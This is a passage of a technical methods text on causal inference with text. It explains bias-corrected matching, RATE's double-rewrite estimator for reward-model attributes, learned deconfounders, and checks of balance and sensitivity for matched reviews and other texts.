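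Lin, Ding and Han proved that the corrected estimate approaches the true average effect in large samples if the regression becomes accurate. If the regression stays wrong, the estimate still approaches the true effect, provided that the number of matches keeps growing but remains a small share of the dataset. Statisticians call an estimator that can be right in either of these ways *doubly robust*. Both results require that the analyst has measured every confounder and that overlap holds.

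Double robustness does not ensure that the estimate improves quickly. Plain matching, the special case in which the regression predicts zero for every text, also approaches the true effect eventually, but very slowly if there are many features. A useless regression therefore leaves the analyst with the same scarcity of close matches as plain matching does.

When the regression is accurate and the number of matches grows at a suitable rate, the corrected estimator also reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples. For one version of the estimator, Lin, Ding and Han let the number of matches grow in proportion to n^(2/(2+d)), where n is the number of texts and d the number of features. With 10,000 texts, this formula gives about 40 matches for three features and 5 for ten. These figures are only a rough guide because the theory does not specify the constant of proportionality.

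A correction also raises the best number of matches for single-text estimates. In an earlier example, the k-th match had a systematic error of 0.01 · k stars and a random error of 0.6 stars. The best number of matches was about 20, with a typical error of 0.17 stars. If a regression removes 80% of the systematic error, the best number rises to about 55 and the typical error falls to 0.10 stars.

Distant matches remain harmful if the regression is wrong. Hui and Chan simulated data with six features and found that the corrected estimators had much lower mean squared errors than the uncorrected ones. Adding matches helped when the regression was close to the truth, but could add appreciable bias when it was further off. They therefore advise against letting the number of matches grow with the dataset, even though double robustness requires this growth when the regression is wrong. An analyst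 can compare the corrected estimates for 1, 5 and 20 matches. If they drift steadily in one direction, the regression probably doesn't describe the more distant matches well.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap misstates the uncertainty

The bootstrap, which many analysts would use to get a standard error, gives the wrong answer for matching with a fixed number of matches. It draws many new datasets of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and reruns the whole procedure on each. The spread of the estimates serves as the standard error. Abadie and Imbens showed in 2008 that this is wrong, as Lin and Han (2024) recount in *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators*, and the mistake doesn't disappear as the dataset grows.

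The variance depends on how often the estimator uses each candidate as a match. If ten reviews share one match, any peculiarity of that match enters the average ten times. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original texts and repeats others, so its pattern of shared matches differs from that of a fresh sample. With one match per text, this pattern depends on a few neighbours, however large the dataset is.

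Lin and Han proved that the ordinary bootstrap becomes valid if the number of matches M grows with the dataset. For the corrected estimator, the regression must also be accurate enough. One of their conditions is that log(n/M)/M approaches zero, where n is the number of texts. With 10,000 texts, this ratio is 2.7 for three matches and 0.05 for 100. The result therefore does not justify bootstrapping with the small numbers of matches common in practice.

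With few matches, an analyst can use a method from Abadie and Imbens that needs no resampling. She finds each text's nearest neighbour with the *same* value of the target concept and halves the squared difference between their outputs. This estimates σ², the variance of outputs among texts with the same features. The variance of the estimated average effect for N texts with the old value is then

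(1/N²) · [ Σᵢ σ²(xᵢ) + Σⱼ (Kⱼ/M)² · σ²(xⱼ) ]

With one match per text, a candidate used ten times contributes 100 times as much variance as a candidate used once. This matters for text embeddings, where a few texts are often the nearest neighbours of many others. The formula covers the uncertainty for the given texts, but uncertainty for new texts also includes how much the effect varies from text to text. Neither the formula nor the bootstrap accounts for bias that the correction missed.

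### Applying the correction to a classifier

No published study seems to have used this correction to estimate a concept's effect on a classifier. The formulas apply unchanged, because they require only an outcome, a concept with two values and a set of features. The method has yet to be tested on CEBaB or LIBERTy.

The analyst predicts the classifier's output with a regression because running the classifier itself requires a complete text, and the counterfactual text is missing. The regression needs only the features that the counterfactual text shares with the original. If changing the ambiance leaves the food score at 6, for example, the analyst can predict the average output for reviews with good ambiance and a food score of 6.

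As with the candidate set, the analyst can fit the regression to as many unlabelled reviews as she likes. If food were the only feature, a few hundred would be enough. If outputs have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars around the regression and half the reviews describe good food, 400 reviews estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.08 stars. At an imbalance of 10%, this adds only 0.008 stars of uncertainty to the estimated effect. A larger sample is mainly useful for fitting more features, curved relationships and interactions.

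Good candidate features are the predicted probabilities of the other concepts, text length, and measures of style such as sentence length or the number of exclamation marks. As in ConVecs, predicted probabilities capture differences in degree that yes-or-no labels don't capture, so the regression can adjust for these differences.

The regression should be fitted to different texts from those used as matches. A very flexible regression can nearly memorise the outputs on the texts it was fitted to. If the match is one of them, μ̂₁(z(m)) will be close to f(m), the two will cancel, and the corrected estimate will be close to μ̂₁(z(x)) − f(x). This is a pure regression estimate, so the match no longer helps correct the regression's errors. To avoid this without wasting data, the analyst can divide the candidates into five parts and correct the matches in each part with a regression fitted to the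 other four. Lin, Ding and Han use this method, called *cross-fitting*, in one version of their estimator. The candidate set should also exclude the classifier's own training texts, because a classifier may give more extreme outputs on texts it has memorised.

When the output is a list of five probabilities, the analyst fits one regression for each. If all five are least-squares regressions with an intercept and the same features, their predictions add up to 1, so the corrected effects still add up to zero. A corrected probability for a single text can fall below 0 or above 1, which is a sign of a poor match or a poor regression. Cutting these values off at 0 or 1 would bring some bias back into the average.

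An analyst can also use the corrected differences to see how the effect varies between groups of texts. In *Matching-Based Nonparametric Estimation of Group Average Treatment Effects*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) match on all the features, correct the differences with a regression, and average them over people with similar values of one feature, such as age. An analyst could do the same to find out whether rude service affects the classifier more in short reviews than in long ones.

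### Comparison with the S-learner

A simpler approach is to use a regression and no matches. An *S-learner* fits a single regression g to all texts, with the target concept as one of the inputs, and takes the difference between two predictions:

g(c′, z(x)) − g(c, z(x))

Abraham and colleagues included a version of this method in their comparison on CEBaB. It needs no candidate set once the regression is fitted, and it avoids the noise from individual matches. If the regression is right, the method should therefore estimate the average effect more precisely than corrected matching.

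Any mistake in an S-learner's regression directly affects its estimates. In the interaction example, better food adds 2.1 stars when the service is bad and 1.6 when it is good. If all four combinations of food and service are equally common, a linear S-learner without an interaction term estimates the effect of food as 1.85 stars for every review. This is the correct average, but it is wrong by 0.25 stars for each review. Matching on service gives the correct effect for both kinds of review without any correction.

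Many regressions penalise large coefficients to avoid overfitting, which also affects the two methods differently. In an S-learner, the penalty can shrink the estimated effect of the target concept or assign part of it to a correlated concept. In corrected matching, the target concept is not an input, so the penalty shrinks only the correction, and the estimate moves towards that of plain matching.

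When the regression is fitted separately for each of the target concept's two values, corrected matching differs from pure regression by the weighted average of the regression's errors on the candidates. Analysts can compute both estimates with little extra work. If the estimates differ by more than noise would explain, the regression is inaccurate for the kinds of text that most need it. Even if the estimates agree, both may be wrong because of a feature that neither method uses.

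### Where the correction fails

The regression may have to extrapolate, because it is fitted to texts with the new value but makes predictions for texts with the old one. Suppose most reviews with good ambiance have food scores between 7 and 9, where the classifier's ratings are close to the maximum and rise by only 0.1 stars per point. A review with bad ambiance has a food score of 3, and its closest match has a score of 6. A straight line fitted mainly to the high scores subtracts 0.3 stars for the three-point difference. If the ratings actually rise by 0.3 stars per point below 6, the correction should be 0.9 stars, so an error of 0.6 stars remains.

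Wu, Zeng and colleagues list this dependence on extrapolation as a weakness that corrected matching shares with pure regression and that plain matching avoids. The risk is greatest when an embedding reveals the target concept and therefore places no texts with the new value near the original. Neubrander and colleagues simulated linear outcomes, but a real classifier's outputs may not stay linear where there are no data.

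Fitting a separate regression for each value of the target concept captures interactions between that concept and the other features, but not interactions among the other features. If noise lowers the rating only when the food is bad, a regression with one slope for noise will correct too much for some pairs and too little for others. These errors cancel in the average only if the matches have the same mix of good and bad food as the reviews used to fit the regression.

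A regression can correct too much when it includes a feature that the target concept partly causes. In the earlier example of wordy complaints, length added 0.20 stars to the estimated effect of better service, but 0.075 of those stars were part of the total effect because they came from words about what the waiter did. A regression that includes total length subtracts all 0.20 stars and leaves the estimate 0.075 stars too low. Counting only the words in sentences that don't mention the service would be better, although bad service can also make a reviewer write more about everything else. Subtracting the full 0.20 is correct if the analyst wants the direct effect, with length held fixed.

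**Unmeasured differences.** At best, the correction works as well as an exact match on the measured features. In the earlier example, matching on food labels with 90% accuracy left the estimated effect of ambiance 0.32 stars too high. A regression on the same labels predicts the same output for both texts in each pair, so it leaves that error unchanged. It also can't correct for differences in price, warmth or any other property that affects the classifier but that the features don't capture. More texts and a more flexible regression don't help. The analyst needs features that carry the missing information, perhaps learned from a model's internal representation of the text.

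## Correcting for differences that no label records

Nobody can list every way two reviews differ, so an outcome regression always leaves some differences out. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) try to make the unlisted differences cancel by rewriting each text twice. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) instead use a language model's internal representation to learn which differences matter, and adjust for those.

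### Rewriting a text there and back

Reward models score a language model's answers, and developers use them to train it. Reber and colleagues study how much an attribute such as length or sentiment changes the score. A language model can be asked to rewrite an answer so that only this attribute changes, and the two scores can then be compared, but rewriters make other changes too. GPT-4o, the rewriter in this study, nearly always corrects typos. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only for grammar edits.

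RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, therefore never uses the original text's score. Write Re(x, c) for a rewrite of x that gives the concept the value c. For a text that starts with the value 0, the estimated effect is

f(Re(x, 1)) − f(Re(Re(x, 1), 0))

and for a text that starts with the value 1, it is

f(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − f(Re(x, 0))

Both terms now come from rewritten texts. In one printed example, GPT-4o lengthened a sloppy, lower-case forum post about shooter games, and the reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, the reward fell only to 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with a single rewrite and 0.007 with the double rewrite. Most of the initial increase probably came from tidying up the post.

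Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects have the same distribution whichever way it changes the concept. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts, one for the concept and the features the rewriter leaves unchanged, and one for the features it may change. The second part then has the same average on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels.

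If the score is not additive, the double rewrite can measure the effect for a text that differs from the original. In the earlier table of interactions, better service adds 1.5 stars when the food is bad and 1.0 when it is good. Suppose a rewriter always makes bad food sound good. For a review with bad food and bad service, a single rewrite gives 4.6 − 1.5 = 3.1 stars and the double rewrite gives 4.6 − 3.6 = 1.0. The double rewrite is much closer to the true effect of 1.5, but it gives the effect for a review with good food.

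### Experiments with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again. Neither rewrite had typos, and both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite method compares the original with the first rewrite and gives an effect of −2.0, while the double-rewrite method compares the two rewrites and gives 0.

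As the share of misspelled words rose, the estimates from a single rewrite and from a plain comparison of the two groups both became increasingly negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. The single rewrite failed because only one group had typos to fix. Fixing typos raises the estimated effect when the rewriter adds the attribute and lowers it when the rewriter removes it. If the two groups had been the same size and had equally many typos, these errors would have cancelled without a second rewrite.

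Another test used a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT and about 9,000 film reviews. Reber and colleagues selected the reviews so that length became more and more correlated with sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation increased, the estimated effect of length grew in the plain comparison, drifted downwards but stayed near zero with the single rewrite, and did not change with RATE. The true effect in both tests is about zero, so they show that RATE doesn't produce false effects, but not that it estimates the size of a real effect correctly.

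On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE's corrected comparison did. One of these models was designed to reduce another's bias towards long answers, and RATE estimated a smaller improvement than the plain comparison did.

### Where the double rewrite fails

The second rewrite may not return the concept to its original strength. One answer in the sentiment data was labeled "negative" although it called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, and it scored 0.100. The positive rewrite called the soup wonderful and scored 0.102. When that version was rewritten as negative, it called the soup disappointing and scored 0.051. The double rewrite measures the gap between the positive and negative versions GPT-4o writes, which here is much larger than the gap between the original and its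 positive version.

A second rewrite also does not supply the changes in other concepts that belong to a total effect, such as those in LIBERTy.

Random side effects of an edit average out of a signed effect such as RATE's, but they raise a flip rate, the share of answers that an edit changes, because every changed answer adds to it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1% of its answers. They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reanalysed a study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were still significant.

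*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language models that grade texts, deals with side effects by screening the rewrites. It treats the difference between the two texts in a rewritten pair as the sum of the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being graded, other side effects, and noise. The checks only need to keep the unintended parts small compared with the intended change.

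### Matching there and back

Retrieved matches are faster to obtain than rewrites, so it would be useful if the same method worked for them. An analyst could match a review x to a review m with the new value of the concept, match m back to another review m′ with the old value, and use f(m) − f(m′) as the estimate. She has to exclude x from the second search, because otherwise m′ will often be x and the estimate will be the ordinary matched difference.

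Take an additive classifier with one off-target feature Z and sensitivity β. Let d₁ be the average change in Z on the way there, Z(m) − Z(x), and d₂ the average change on the way back, Z(m′) − Z(m). Then

error of the ordinary match = β · d₁

error of the round trip = −β · d₂

The round trip therefore helps only if the change on the way back is smaller than the change on the way there. The same formulas apply to rewrites:

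| Off-target change | Way there | Way back | Error, one step | Error, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting correction, such as fixing typos | d | 0 | βd | 0 |
| Repeated change, such as cutting ten words each time | d | d | βd | −βd |
| Correlated concept | d | −d | βd | βd |

RATE works when side effects are like the typo corrections. Retrieved matches have the problem in the last row. If good food goes with good ambiance, a search for a text with better ambiance tends to return one that also describes better food, and the reverse happens in a search for worse ambiance. The difference in food quality changes sign along with the target concept, so subtraction does not remove it.

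In the earlier example, where food labels are 90% accurate, 40% of the reviews with negative ambiance describe good food. Among their matches with positive ambiance and the same food labels, 59% do. Among the matches of those matches, the share is 40% again. Both estimates are too high by 0.19 × 1.90 = 0.36 stars. They agree because the second match corrects nothing, but an analyst who tried both methods might take the agreement as confirmation.

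Rewriters can also have this problem. Imai and Nakamura point out that language models learn which words go together in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept may also change correlated ones. If a rewriter makes the food sound better or worse whenever it does the same to the service, RATE does not remove the bias.

A round trip between real texts removes differences between the original texts and the candidate set as a whole. Suppose the candidates come from a website where reviews are 40 words longer than the originals, and the classifier subtracts 0.05 stars for every ten words. An ordinary match scores 0.2 stars too low, but m and m′ both come from that website, so the error cancels when their scores are compared. Matching the original directly to two candidates, one with each value of the concept, also cancels the error and avoids having to match a text that is itself a match.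 Both methods require the extra length to be the same for both values of the concept.

### Learning a summary of the confounders

Imai and Nakamura designed their method for experiments in which people read randomly assigned texts and respond to them. If the explained classifier takes the reader's place, the steps are:

1. Have an open-weight language model write each text, or repeat an existing text word for word, and record its internal representation R. With Llama 3, Imai and Nakamura used the 4,096 numbers in the last layer at the final word or word fragment.
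2. Train a neural network that compresses R into a summary h(R) and predicts the outcome from it. The network has separate branches for texts with and without the target concept.
3. On other texts, fit a model that predicts the concept from h(R). This gives a propensity score ê.
4. Combine the two predictions μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ with the propensity score, and average over texts that played no part in the training.

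With C equal to 1 if the text has the concept and 0 otherwise, each text contributes

μ̂₁(h) − μ̂₀(h) + C · ( f(x) − μ̂₁(h) ) / ê(h) − (1 − C) · ( f(x) − μ̂₀(h) ) / (1 − ê(h))

Like bias-corrected matching, this estimator is a regression estimate plus a weighted average of the regression's errors. Its weights come from the propensity score instead of from how often each text serves as a match.

Imai and Nakamura call h(R) a *deconfounder*. It has to satisfy

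E[ f(X) | C, h(R) ] = E[ f(X) | C, R ]

Once the concept and the summary are known, the rest of R does not improve the prediction of the outcome. The summary can contain price, warmth or length even if no one has labeled them. Adjusting for all of R would leave no overlap, because R determines the whole text.

The separate branches are an advantage over the outcome-trained encoder of the earlier benchmarks, which had to represent the service to predict the stars. Here the analyst supplies the service label, so the summary doesn't need to contain it. Gui and Veitch also train their representation to predict the concept, which Imai and Nakamura avoid because it would bring the concept back into the summary. However, their training objective doesn't penalise a summary that reveals the concept, and in their simulations h(R) had 2,048 numbers, half as many as R, which is more than enough to encode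 it. The analyst must therefore check that the propensity scores stay away from 0 and 1.

The learned predictions could also serve as the outcome regression in corrected matching. The analyst would compute μ̂₁(h) for the match minus μ̂₁(h) for the original text, then subtract the result from the matched difference. This would extend the correction to unlabelled features, but nobody seems to have tested it.

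### The separability assumption

The method depends on *separability*, which requires that the confounding features do not determine the target concept and that changing the target concept does not change the confounding features.

Imai and Nakamura illustrate separability with two sets of toy sentences. In the first, the target concept is a male pronoun and the confounding feature is a mention of a lawyer or doctor. The two are correlated, but "He is a doctor" can become "She is a doctor" without changing the profession. In the second, the target concept is the title "Mr." and the confounding feature is a male pronoun. Changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so separability fails.

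Correlation alone is therefore not a problem. But the companion paper *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) shows that separability implies that every value of the confounding features can occur with every value of the concept. Imai and Nakamura check this with a score between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the summary covers the same range of values in texts with and without the concept.

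They also suggest checking the estimate more directly by having a person or a language model change only the concept in each text, then seeing whether the edited texts give the same estimate. An experiment with human readers would require new responses, but an analyst studying a classifier only has to run it again.

### Simulated and real biographies

For their simulation, Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3 write 4,000 biographies of invented politicians. The target concept was a military background, which they identified by three keywords. The confounders were the sentiment of the text and a topic covering politics and education. They simulated the outcomes, with a true effect between 10 and 20, and hid the confounders from every method. In another version, the concept and the confounder were two topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator", which probably violates separability. The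 table shows the bias over 200 repetitions.

| Method | Separable, moderate confounding | Separable, strong confounding | Not separable, moderate confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.95 | 86.0 | 4.39 |
| Pryzant and colleagues | 3.44 | 112 | 7.56 |
| Gui and Veitch | 2.09 | 208 | 12.1 |
| Imai and Nakamura | −1.07 | −14.6 | 6.70 |

With separable features, the deconfounder removed most of the bias. Under moderate confounding, 95% of its confidence intervals contained the true effect, as they should. Under strong confounding, it did far better than the other methods, but its remaining bias was about as large as the effect itself. Without separability, its estimates were further off than the unadjusted ones, and none of its intervals contained the true effect. There was a warning sign in this case, because many of the propensity scores for texts without the concept were close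 to zero.

Imai and Nakamura then applied the deconfounder to an experiment in which 1,886 people rated real biographies of congressional candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 362 of the 5,291 ratings were for candidates with a military background. The estimated effect of that background was 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Pryzant and colleagues' method gave −4.3, and Gui and Veitch's gave an implausible 45.7. For these two methods, every propensity score was below 0.01 or above 0.99. The deconfounder's estimate is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the true effect is unknown.

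### Concepts that cannot change alone

Some concepts cannot be separated from the rest of the text. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, give the example of ideological orientation, which cannot change in a passage without changing its rhetoric, framing and content. They recommend defining the concept broadly enough to include whatever must change with it, and treating only the remaining features as confounders. The estimate is then of the effect of this broader concept. They also warn that a learned summary can mix the concept with the confounders even if the features themselves are separable.

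One approach requires less overlap because it estimates the effect of making a concept more common instead of comparing texts that have it with texts that lack it. For example, if 20% of sentences contain an argument, doubling the odds raises this to 33%. In an application of this approach, the effect of an argument for supporting protesters in Hong Kong depended on where it appeared in the text, which a single average effect would hide.

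In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) note that Imai and Nakamura's method requires the analyst to choose the concept in advance. Wibisono and Wang's method instead searches for the feature with the largest effect. Changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning, so the user specifies which content must stay the same, and the method searches only the rest, such as the style.

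In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues generate texts by strengthening a feature inside a language model as it writes. They measure how strongly each text expresses the feature, and remove this measure from the embeddings before adjusting for the embeddings. In simulations, this worked much better than adjusting for the full embeddings. But like the erasure that Neubrander and colleagues tested, it can remove confounders along with the concept. This risk is greatest for collected texts such as restaurant reviews, where nobody has varied the service independently of the food.

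## Testing whether matched texts are still unbalanced

An analyst can check a matched comparison without knowing the true effect by looking for differences between the two groups of texts that are unrelated to the target concept. The simplest checks compare features she has measured, such as food quality or length. Broader checks can also find differences she didn't think of, but they don't show whether those differences affect the classifier's output.

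### Differences in measured features

The usual measure of imbalance is the *standardized mean difference*, or SMD. For a feature Z, it is

SMD = ( Z̄₁ − Z̄₀ ) / s, with s = √( (s₁² + s₀²) / 2 )

Z̄₁ is the feature's average among the matched texts with the new value of the target concept, and Z̄₀ is its average among those with the old value. s₁ and s₀ are the feature's standard deviations in the two groups before matching. Dividing by s puts features with different units, such as words and percentages, on the same scale. *Testing Biased Randomization Assumptions and Quantifying Imperfect Matching and Residual Confounding* (Chen, Heng and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb from medical research that every SMD should be between −0.1 and 0.1 after matching.

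Matching on one set of features can leave others unbalanced. In *Matching with Text Data* (2018), Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues studied 2,401 intensive-care patients with sepsis, about half of whom had an ultrasound scan of the heart. The nurses' notes mentioned Lasix, a drug for heart failure, for 10% of the scanned patients and 28% of the others, an SMD of about −0.47. Matching on a propensity score computed from numerical data, such as lab results, barely reduced this gap, but matching on the notes as well reduced it considerably. *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records* (2023) reports the same pattern for 30 text features that clinicians chose. But in the sepsis study, including the notes only raised the estimated effect of the scan on survival from 4.8 to 5.0 percentage points.

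To see how much each imbalance matters, the analyst can multiply it by the classifier's sensitivity to that feature, estimated with an outcome regression. The table shows the results for 400 invented ambiance pairs, with BERT's average effects used for the classifier's sensitivities to food and service.

| Feature | Positive ambiance | Negative ambiance | SMD | Sensitivity (stars) | Added error (stars) |
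|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 62% | 58% | 0.09 | 1.90 | 0.08 |
| Good service | 55% | 59% | −0.08 | 1.42 | −0.06 |
| Length in words | 80 | 92 | −0.20 | −0.005 per word | 0.06 |
| Exclamation marks | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Exclamation marks have by far the largest SMD but add no error, because this classifier doesn't use them. Food adds the most error, even though its SMD passes the rule of thumb. At an SMD of exactly 0.1, food would add 0.085 stars of error, more than half of the 0.15-star gap between the true effects of ambiance and service.

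The errors add up to 0.08 stars, the amount a bias correction would subtract. The analyst can also check some sensitivities directly. For example, she can delete the exclamation marks from the reviews and rerun the classifier to confirm that it ignores them.

Comparing averages is enough only if the classifier's response is linear. Hartman, Hazlett and Sadeghpour (2026), in *Inference with weights*, note that if the expected outcome is a linear function of a set of features, balancing those features is enough, however they relate to the treatment. But suppose a classifier lowers its rating only for reviews of more than 200 words. The two sides could have the same average length but different shares of reviews above that length. The analyst would then need to add that share to the table as a separate feature.

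Individual rows can also be misleading when features are correlated. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feature's contribution to confounding is proportional to its relevance to the treatment times its relevance to the outcome only in special cases, such as when features are independent and have additive effects. If long reviews also contain more complaints, a regression may attribute the complaints' effect to length, making the row for length wrong even if the total is right.

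### Training a second classifier to tell the sides apart

A table of SMDs covers only the features somebody chose to measure. To look for other differences, the analyst can train a second classifier, here called the *detector*, to predict which side a text comes from:

1. Remove the target concept from all the matched texts.
2. Split the pairs at random into two halves and train the detector on one half.
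3. In each pair of the other half, let the detector pick the text that is more likely to have had the new value.
4. Count the correct picks.

If nothing in the remaining text is related to the concept, the picks are no better than coin flips. With 400 test pairs, about 200 picks would then be correct, with a standard deviation of 10, so 250 correct picks would be clear evidence of imbalance.

If reviews on one side praise the ambiance and reviews on the other criticise it, a detector that reads the full texts could use this difference to be right nearly every time, even if every match were a perfect counterfactual. Erasing the concept from an embedding also erases the imbalance that the test is meant to find. Masking the words or sentences about the ambiance is better, but traces may remain. The analyst can measure these traces by masking edit pairs like those in CEBaB, where only the ambiance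 should differ, and running the trained detector on them. If it is right in 55% of the edit pairs and 62% of the matched pairs, some of its success with the matched pairs probably comes from such traces.

Chen and colleagues describe a related test by Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov that doesn't require splitting the data. It trains the detector on all the pairs, then repeatedly swaps the labels at random within pairs and retrains it. The p-value is the share of retrained detectors that do at least as well as the original. A detector can combine many small differences that separate tests of each feature would miss. On one published dataset of matched pairs, this test found a significant imbalance at the 5% level, although no single feature differed significantly even at the 10% level.

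Even a small imbalance can give a significant result if there are enough test pairs. With 10,000 pairs, 52% correct picks would be four standard deviations above chance, while with 100 pairs even 58% would not be significant. The imbalance may also be harmless. In the example above, a detector could succeed by counting exclamation marks, which the explained classifier might ignore. The analyst should therefore find out which features the detector relies on and whether the classifier reacts to them.

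A review that is matched more than once can appear in both halves, and the detector may then recognise it instead of detecting a general difference. All pairs that share a review should therefore be in the same half. The coin-flip calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they are not if they share reviews.

### Asking people to compare the texts

People can read two matched texts and judge how similar they are. Mozer and colleagues used such judgements to compare 130 matching methods, which combined 26 ways of representing a text with five ways of measuring distance. They used each method to pair Fox News articles with CNN articles from a set of 3,361. Thirteen methods found no matches. The others found 30,647 different pairs, more than three-quarters of which were each found by only one method.

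Mozer and colleagues selected 505 pairs of articles and recruited 505 people online to rate them from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (about the same event). The participants first practised on three example pairs. The researchers excluded 52 people who failed an attention check, which left about nine ratings per pair.

The best methods compared word counts by cosine similarity. One of them found 582 pairs with an average rating of 7.1. Methods based on a topic model, which represents each article by its mix of subjects, found fewer pairs when the matches were better. A coarse version found 1,605 pairs with an average rating of 1.4, and a finer version found only 50 pairs, with an average of 5.7. The researchers also trained a model to predict the ratings from the computed distances. On 472 new pairs, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with people's ratings, so the researchers could use it to evaluate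 further methods on similar articles without new raters.

These ratings measure whether two articles cover the same event, which suited a study of media bias, but two articles about the same plane crash can differ in tone and length. Mozer and colleagues warn that human ratings are useful only if people can tell confounding differences from irrelevant ones. They compared lists of medical concepts instead for the sepsis patients' notes, which laypeople could not judge.

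The classifier being explained may also react to things that readers hardly notice. And a similarity rating doesn't show which review describes better food. In pairs with an average rating of 7, the differences could average out, or the food could always be slightly better in the reviews with the same kind of ambiance. It would be more informative to hide the remarks about the ambiance and ask raters which review in each pair describes better food. If they choose the one with positive ambiance much more than half the time, the pairs are unbalanced on food.

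### Checks that the matching did not optimise

Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, recommend several checks because they think no single measure of balance is best for texts. Their method matches texts on topics and on how strongly the words in each text predict the treatment. They first check that the matched groups are balanced on topics and on the words that best predicted the treatment before matching. If the texts are restaurant reviews and the treatment is ambiance, these words might include "delicious" and "overpriced", but the check should leave out words about the ambiance itself.

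A method will often do well on the measures it was designed to balance, so Roberts and colleagues also compare the texts by their sequences of characters. This comparison takes account of word order, which their matching method ignores. Document length should be checked separately, because their method can match a short text to a long one if both cover the same topics in the same proportions.

Finally, they read the matched pairs. In a study of censorship on Chinese social media, their method matched two posts about protests in the city of Shifang. The censored post was an angry account of restaurants refusing to serve the police, and its match was a sober notice that the authorities had cancelled the disputed project. Both are about the same event, but a reader can easily see that they differ in tone, which might affect whether a post gets censored.

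Roberts and colleagues also tested the matching method in a simulation with a true effect of −0.2. They used 3,201 real journal articles, simulated the treatment and the outcome, and hid the only confounder, which was whether an article used quantitative methods. Matching removed most of the bias, reducing it from −0.113 to −0.022, but only 83% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. The confounding that remains after text matching can thus still make the intervals unreliable.

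### The residual sensitivity value

Chen and colleagues convert the result of a detector test into a measure of how far the pairs are from a randomised experiment. In a randomised experiment with pairs, a coin flip decides which member of each pair gets the treatment. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed a model that relaxes this assumption. For the two members of a pair,

1/Γ ≤ Pr(first treated, second not) / Pr(second treated, first not) ≤ Γ

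If Γ is 1, both members of a matched pair are equally likely to be the treated one. If Γ is 2, each member's chance can be anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. Nobody assigns ambiance to reviews at random, but Γ still limits how well anyone could use the other measured features of two paired reviews to predict which one praises the ambiance.

For a given Γ, the detector's probability of picking correctly in a pair is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The *residual sensitivity value* (RSV) is the smallest Γ that the test does not reject. Suppose the detector picks correctly in 250 of 400 pairs. If Γ is 1, it would average at most 200 correct picks, so the test rejects that value. If Γ is 1.4, it would average at most 233, and the chance of 250 or more is at most about 5%, so the RSV is about 1.4. Chen and colleagues also swap the two halves, test again, and adjust the significance level for the two tests.

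The analyst then uses the RSV when she tests the effect of ambiance. Suppose the review with positive ambiance gets the higher rating in 230 of the 400 pairs. If the pairs were randomised, the p-value would be about 0.002. With a Γ of 1.4, the imbalance could produce 233 such pairs on average even if ambiance had no effect, so 230 is no longer evidence of an effect. With 280 such pairs, the result would still be significant.

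Chen and colleagues applied this to a well-known study of critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart. They matched all 1,194 patients under 65 who had the procedure to patients who did not. Under the assumption that assignment was random within pairs, the procedure appeared to increase deaths within 30 days (p = 0.022). But the treated patients were sicker, with an SMD of 0.19 on a severity score. Three versions of the test gave RSVs of 1.21, 2.52 and 5.67, and the effect was no longer significant with any of them. When the researchers kept only 1,061 well-matched pairs, every SMD was below 0.05, none of the tests rejected random assignment, and the effect was not significant (p = 0.79).

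The same pairs gave RSVs from 1.21 to 5.67, so the RSV depends heavily on the test. A weak detector gives a low RSV whether or not the pairs are balanced. The RSV also tends to rise with the number of pairs, because the test can reject higher values of Γ with a larger sample. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, two matching methods left SMDs of 0.12 and 0.30 on the only unbalanced feature, yet both had an average RSV of 1.31. The RSV is therefore a poor way to compare matching methods.

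Using the RSV in the outcome analysis is also very cautious, because the calculation assumes that whatever distinguishes the two sides affects the outcome as strongly as possible. If the detector relied on exclamation marks, the RSV could be high even if the classifier ignores them. Chen and colleagues found that confidence intervals based on the RSV almost always reached the intended coverage but were very wide. When the analyst knows the classifier's sensitivities, the table of added errors measures the effect on the estimate more directly.

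### Placebo checks

A placebo check applies the matching procedure to a case where the analyst knows the true effect is zero. For example, she can match reviews with positive ambiance to other reviews with positive ambiance. Any difference between the ratings of matched reviews is then an error. The spread of these differences measures the noise in estimates for single texts.

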